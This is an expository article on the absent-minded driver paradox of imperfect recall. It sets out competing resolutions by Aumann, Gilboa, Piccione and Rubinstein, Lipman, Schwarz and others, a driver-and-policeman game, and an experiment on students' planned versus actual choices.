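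Without a coin, there is no solution, because the driver always prefers to do the opposite of what he expects himself to do. As in the original puzzle, if he expects to continue at the other intersection, he prefers to exit at this one. If he expects to exit at the other, he must be at the first intersection now, so continuing gives him 4. Ranking plans by V avoids this problem, because he then prefers to always continue.

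The two approaches also differ on the value of the trip. Under one-action control, the best plan is still worth 1.6 at an intersection, whereas V is 4/3. Aumann and colleagues see nothing wrong with a value that rises during the trip, and they use the example of a forgetful passenger to show why.

### Bad plans that pass the test

Every optimal plan passes the test of one-action control, but so do some bad plans. Suppose, in an example not from the published papers, that the payoffs are 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second, and 2 at the end of the highway. The value of a plan is then 1 − p + 2p², so the best plan is to always continue, for a payoff of 2.

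A driver who plans to always exit is certain that he is at the first intersection. Exiting there gives him 1, while if he continues, he expects to exit at the second intersection and get 0. He therefore exits as planned, so the plan passes even though it gives him only half of what he could have had.

The plan p = 1/4 also passes the test, because exiting and continuing are equally good when the two intersections have weights of 1 and 1/4. But the plan's value, 0.875, is the lowest for any p. For a plan that uses a coin, the test requires only that the slope of the plan value be zero, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

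If the driver ranks plans by V and adjusts his belief to each, always exiting is worth 1 and always continuing is worth 2, so he picks the better plan.

Aumann and colleagues can accept this example because, in their account, the driver coordinates his actions in the bar, where he chooses the best plan. They need one-action control only to show that he will not want to change that plan on the road. The example is more troubling for anyone who drops the planning stage.

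### Two agents in one car

Gilboa, another contributor to the 1997 symposium, argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who receive the same payoff. Chance decides which of them acts first, and neither controls the other. If each continues with probability q, an agent acts at the first intersection with probability 1/2 and at the second with probability q/2. His belief that he is at the first is 1/(1 + q), as before, but it now follows from an ordinary application of Bayes' rule because no agent acts twice on one trip. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is q = 2/3.

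Lipman (1997) observes in *More Absentmindedness* that Gilboa makes essentially the same argument as Aumann and colleagues. Lipman also thinks that Gilboa's version resolves the puzzle about the change in value very clearly. The reason seems to be that an agent who gets a turn has learned something that raises the value of the trip. With q = 2/3, the trip is worth 4/3 to each agent before it starts. An agent gets no turn if the other one acts first and exits, which has a probability of 1/6 and a payoff of 0. Leaving out those trips raises the average to 4/3 divided by 5/6, or 1.6. The original driver learns nothing by reaching an intersection, since he knew in the bar that he would reach one. The explanation therefore applies to him only if he resembles two agents.

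The driver differs from the two agents because he has to follow the same instruction at both intersections. The agents have another equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues acts first, so their average payoff is 2, which the driver cannot achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also find it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive as involving two selves who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's behaviour as given.

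### The driver and the policeman

One-action control has an advantage when there is more than one player. Lambert and colleagues give an example in which a policeman chases an absent-minded driver. The driver can leave at either of two exits that she cannot tell apart, or stay on the highway. The policeman can wait for her at the first exit or on the highway, and a camera catches her at the second exit. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

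This game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. If the policeman waits at the first exit with probability r, the driver's expected payoff is p²r + (1 − p)(1 − r). Plotted against p, this curve sags in the middle, so her best reply is always to exit for certain or to continue for certain. But if she does either, the policeman knows where to wait.

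Under one-action control, the game has an equilibrium at p ≈ 0.62 and r ≈ 0.45. The driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing at her current intersection, and the policeman is indifferent between the two places to wait. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game with imperfect recall has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

The driver does badly in this equilibrium, however. Against a policeman who uses r ≈ 0.45, her p of 0.62 gives her an expected payoff of 0.38, while always exiting would give her 0.55. As with the payoffs 1, 0 and 2, the p that passes the test is the one with the lowest expected payoff. A driver who ranked plans by V would avoid that p, because V equals the plan value here too, but then the game would again have no equilibrium.

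### Changing the belief

The driver can also recover the plan value of 4/3 by weighting his possible positions differently. Giving each arrival the same weight yields 1.6. One weighting that Grove and Halpern examine gives each trip the same weight, split equally among its arrivals. On 900 trips with p = 2/3, each trip then counts once, so the average payoff is 1,200/900, or 4/3.

The 300 trips that end at the first exit count fully toward the first intersection, and the other 600 count half, so the first intersection has 600 of the 900 units of weight and α = 2/3. But in the standard calculation, α = 2/3 makes the plan worth 1.56. To get 4/3, the driver must also believe that if he is at the first intersection, a coin that normally comes up "continue" two times in three has only an even chance of doing so. This is because only 300 of the 600 units there belong to trips that go on to the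 second intersection. The first intersection is then worth 1, and the average is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 2 = 4/3.

Schwarz defends this way of assigning belief, and argues that the paradox arises only for "thirders". Suppose the driver's coin is fair. At an intersection there are three possibilities: he is at the first and will exit, he is at the first and will continue, or he is at the second. Thirders give each a probability of 1/3, which agrees with the frequency rule. Halfers give 1/2 to the first possibility and 1/4 to each of the others, reasoning that the driver learns nothing about how the coin lands by arriving at an intersection. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember an earlier waking. If a halfer driver adjusts his belief to each p, his expected payoff at an intersection is 4p − 3p², the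 same as in the bar.

Halfers and drivers who use V thus arrive at the same figures. The halfer uses the ordinary payoff at the next intersection but changes the odds of the coin, whereas a driver who uses V keeps the frequency belief and the true odds but changes the value of the next intersection.

Both approaches can lead someone to lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a fair chance move that leads to one decision on one branch and two indistinguishable decisions on the other. Someone who divides each branch's probability equally among its decisions gives the one-decision branch a probability of 1/2. He will accept a bet that pays $1.10 on that branch and costs $1 on the other. If he gets the same offer at every decision, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents.

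Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, argues that the answer depends on a second choice, between evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner treats his present choice as evidence about what he does at the other intersection, while a causal reasoner considers only what the choice causes. Each of the four combinations leads to a different solution.

In Halpern's simpler proposal from the symposium, a driver who reviews his plan believes that he is at the first intersection, which makes 2/3 the best p again. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that this belief might be justified because the driver would have made any change at the first opportunity, so if he wants to change his plan now, he has had no earlier opportunity. But this doesn't explain why a driver who is content with his plan should rule out being at the second intersection.

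### Giving up the best plan

Some writers are willing to let the driver depart from 2/3. Lipman describes an approach in which the driver assumes that the p he picks now will apply at this intersection and any later one, which leads to the time-consistent plan of exiting with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein cite Lipman and Binmore's *A Note On Imperfect Recall* as arguing that a strategy other than the best plan can be reasonable. Binmore also suggests that the paradox is less telling if the probabilities are objective frequencies.

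Piccione and Rubinstein offer a test that favours the 5/9 plan. Suppose the driver runs a program at each intersection to calculate his probability of continuing. He can accept the result or switch to a program that uses some other fixed probability from now on. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3, and he believes he accepted that at any earlier intersection, he expects 1.6 from accepting it again and 1.8 from switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3. Only a program that tells him to exit with probability 5/9 gives him no reason to replace it. They add that it would be easy to devise another test that this plan fails.

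There is also a case for p ≈ 0.53, which comes from using the frequency belief and adjusting it to each p. Divide each trip into two periods, so that 900 trips with p = 2/3 make 1,800 periods. In 300 of the second periods, the driver has already left at the first exit, so he can rule those out when he sees an intersection. The remaining 1,500 periods have an average payoff of 1.6, which is higher than the average over all 1,800 because the excluded periods all belong to trips that pay 0. On this view the driver does learn something on the road, so it is unsurprising that his best p changes.

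But the p that maximizes an average over periods does not maximize the expected payoff per trip. A driver who continues with probability 0.53 at every intersection earns about 1.28 per trip, and one who exits with probability 5/9 earns about 1.19, both less than the 4/3 from the original plan. If the driver cares about how his trip ends, and not about how many times he anticipates the ending, these lower payoffs are a good reason to keep to 2/3.

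### The missing assumptions

Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that the conflict disappears when someone adds an assumption to the problem, but they reject the claim that one addition is correct and the others are mistakes. The problem does not specify whether the driver plans in advance, or whether he can decide at one intersection what he will do at the next. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, he can do both. Aumann and colleagues let him plan but not control his later actions, and Gilboa allows neither. Battigalli, in the same symposium, gives him control of his later behaviour only at information sets that his plan would never reach. Lipman also objects to the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful person sees his situation.

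Aumann and colleagues complained that no one had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the barber paradox has no explicit scenario either, since no barber could shave exactly the people who don't shave themselves.

They mention Segal's manuscript without discussing it, but the same objection applies. The problem does not require the driver to value the next intersection as he will when he gets there, or to change his belief about where he is according to the plan he is considering. If Segal's point is that the driver cannot commit himself to a revised plan, as Lambert and colleagues suggest, that is also an added assumption.

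The assumption behind V is harder to justify by adding detail to the story. More detail could settle what the driver controls. For example, if he can set a machine to choose for him for the rest of the trip, he controls more than his present action. But more detail would not settle whether the second intersection is worth 2 or 4/3, because the problem already specifies all the payoffs and their probabilities.

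### What people do

The theories predict different behaviour, and Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested some of these predictions with 144 students in Jena, Germany. In the planning stage, the students saw maps of a highway with two exits and a payoff at each possible destination. For each map, they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it at both intersections. In the action stage, each map appeared twice, scattered among 144 decisions, and the students chose a new mixture each time. With so many similar maps, they could rarely tell whether they had seen one before.

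The experiment had four variations. In two of them, a student's first choice for a map applied to the first intersection and the second choice to the second. In the other two, the computer assigned the choices to the intersections at random, so that even a perfect memory would not help. In one variation of each pair, students also guessed which intersection they were at and bet on the guess.

Ten sets of payoffs had the structure of the driver's problem. The standard calculation predicts more exiting in the action stage than in the planning stage for these sets, and one-action control predicts no change. The students continued less in the action stage for all ten sets in all four variations, and the difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level when the order of the choices mattered, and to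 85% when the computer assigned them at random. One set had payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, ten times those in the original problem. In the variation with fixed order and guesses, students planned to continue with a probability of 78% on maps with these payoffs, but chose 44% in the action stage.

Levati and colleagues conclude that people who cannot commit themselves are prone to this inconsistency. Their finding is evidence about what people do, but it does not establish which reasoning is right, because a driver who should keep to 2/3 may still be tempted to leave the highway.

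Where the computer assigned the choices at random, students could guess which intersection they were at no better than chance. Even so, those who guessed the second intersection chose a probability of continuing about 11 percentage points lower than those who guessed the first. Levati and colleagues note that payoff maximisation cannot explain this difference, and suggest that the students sometimes behaved as if they could tell the intersections apart.
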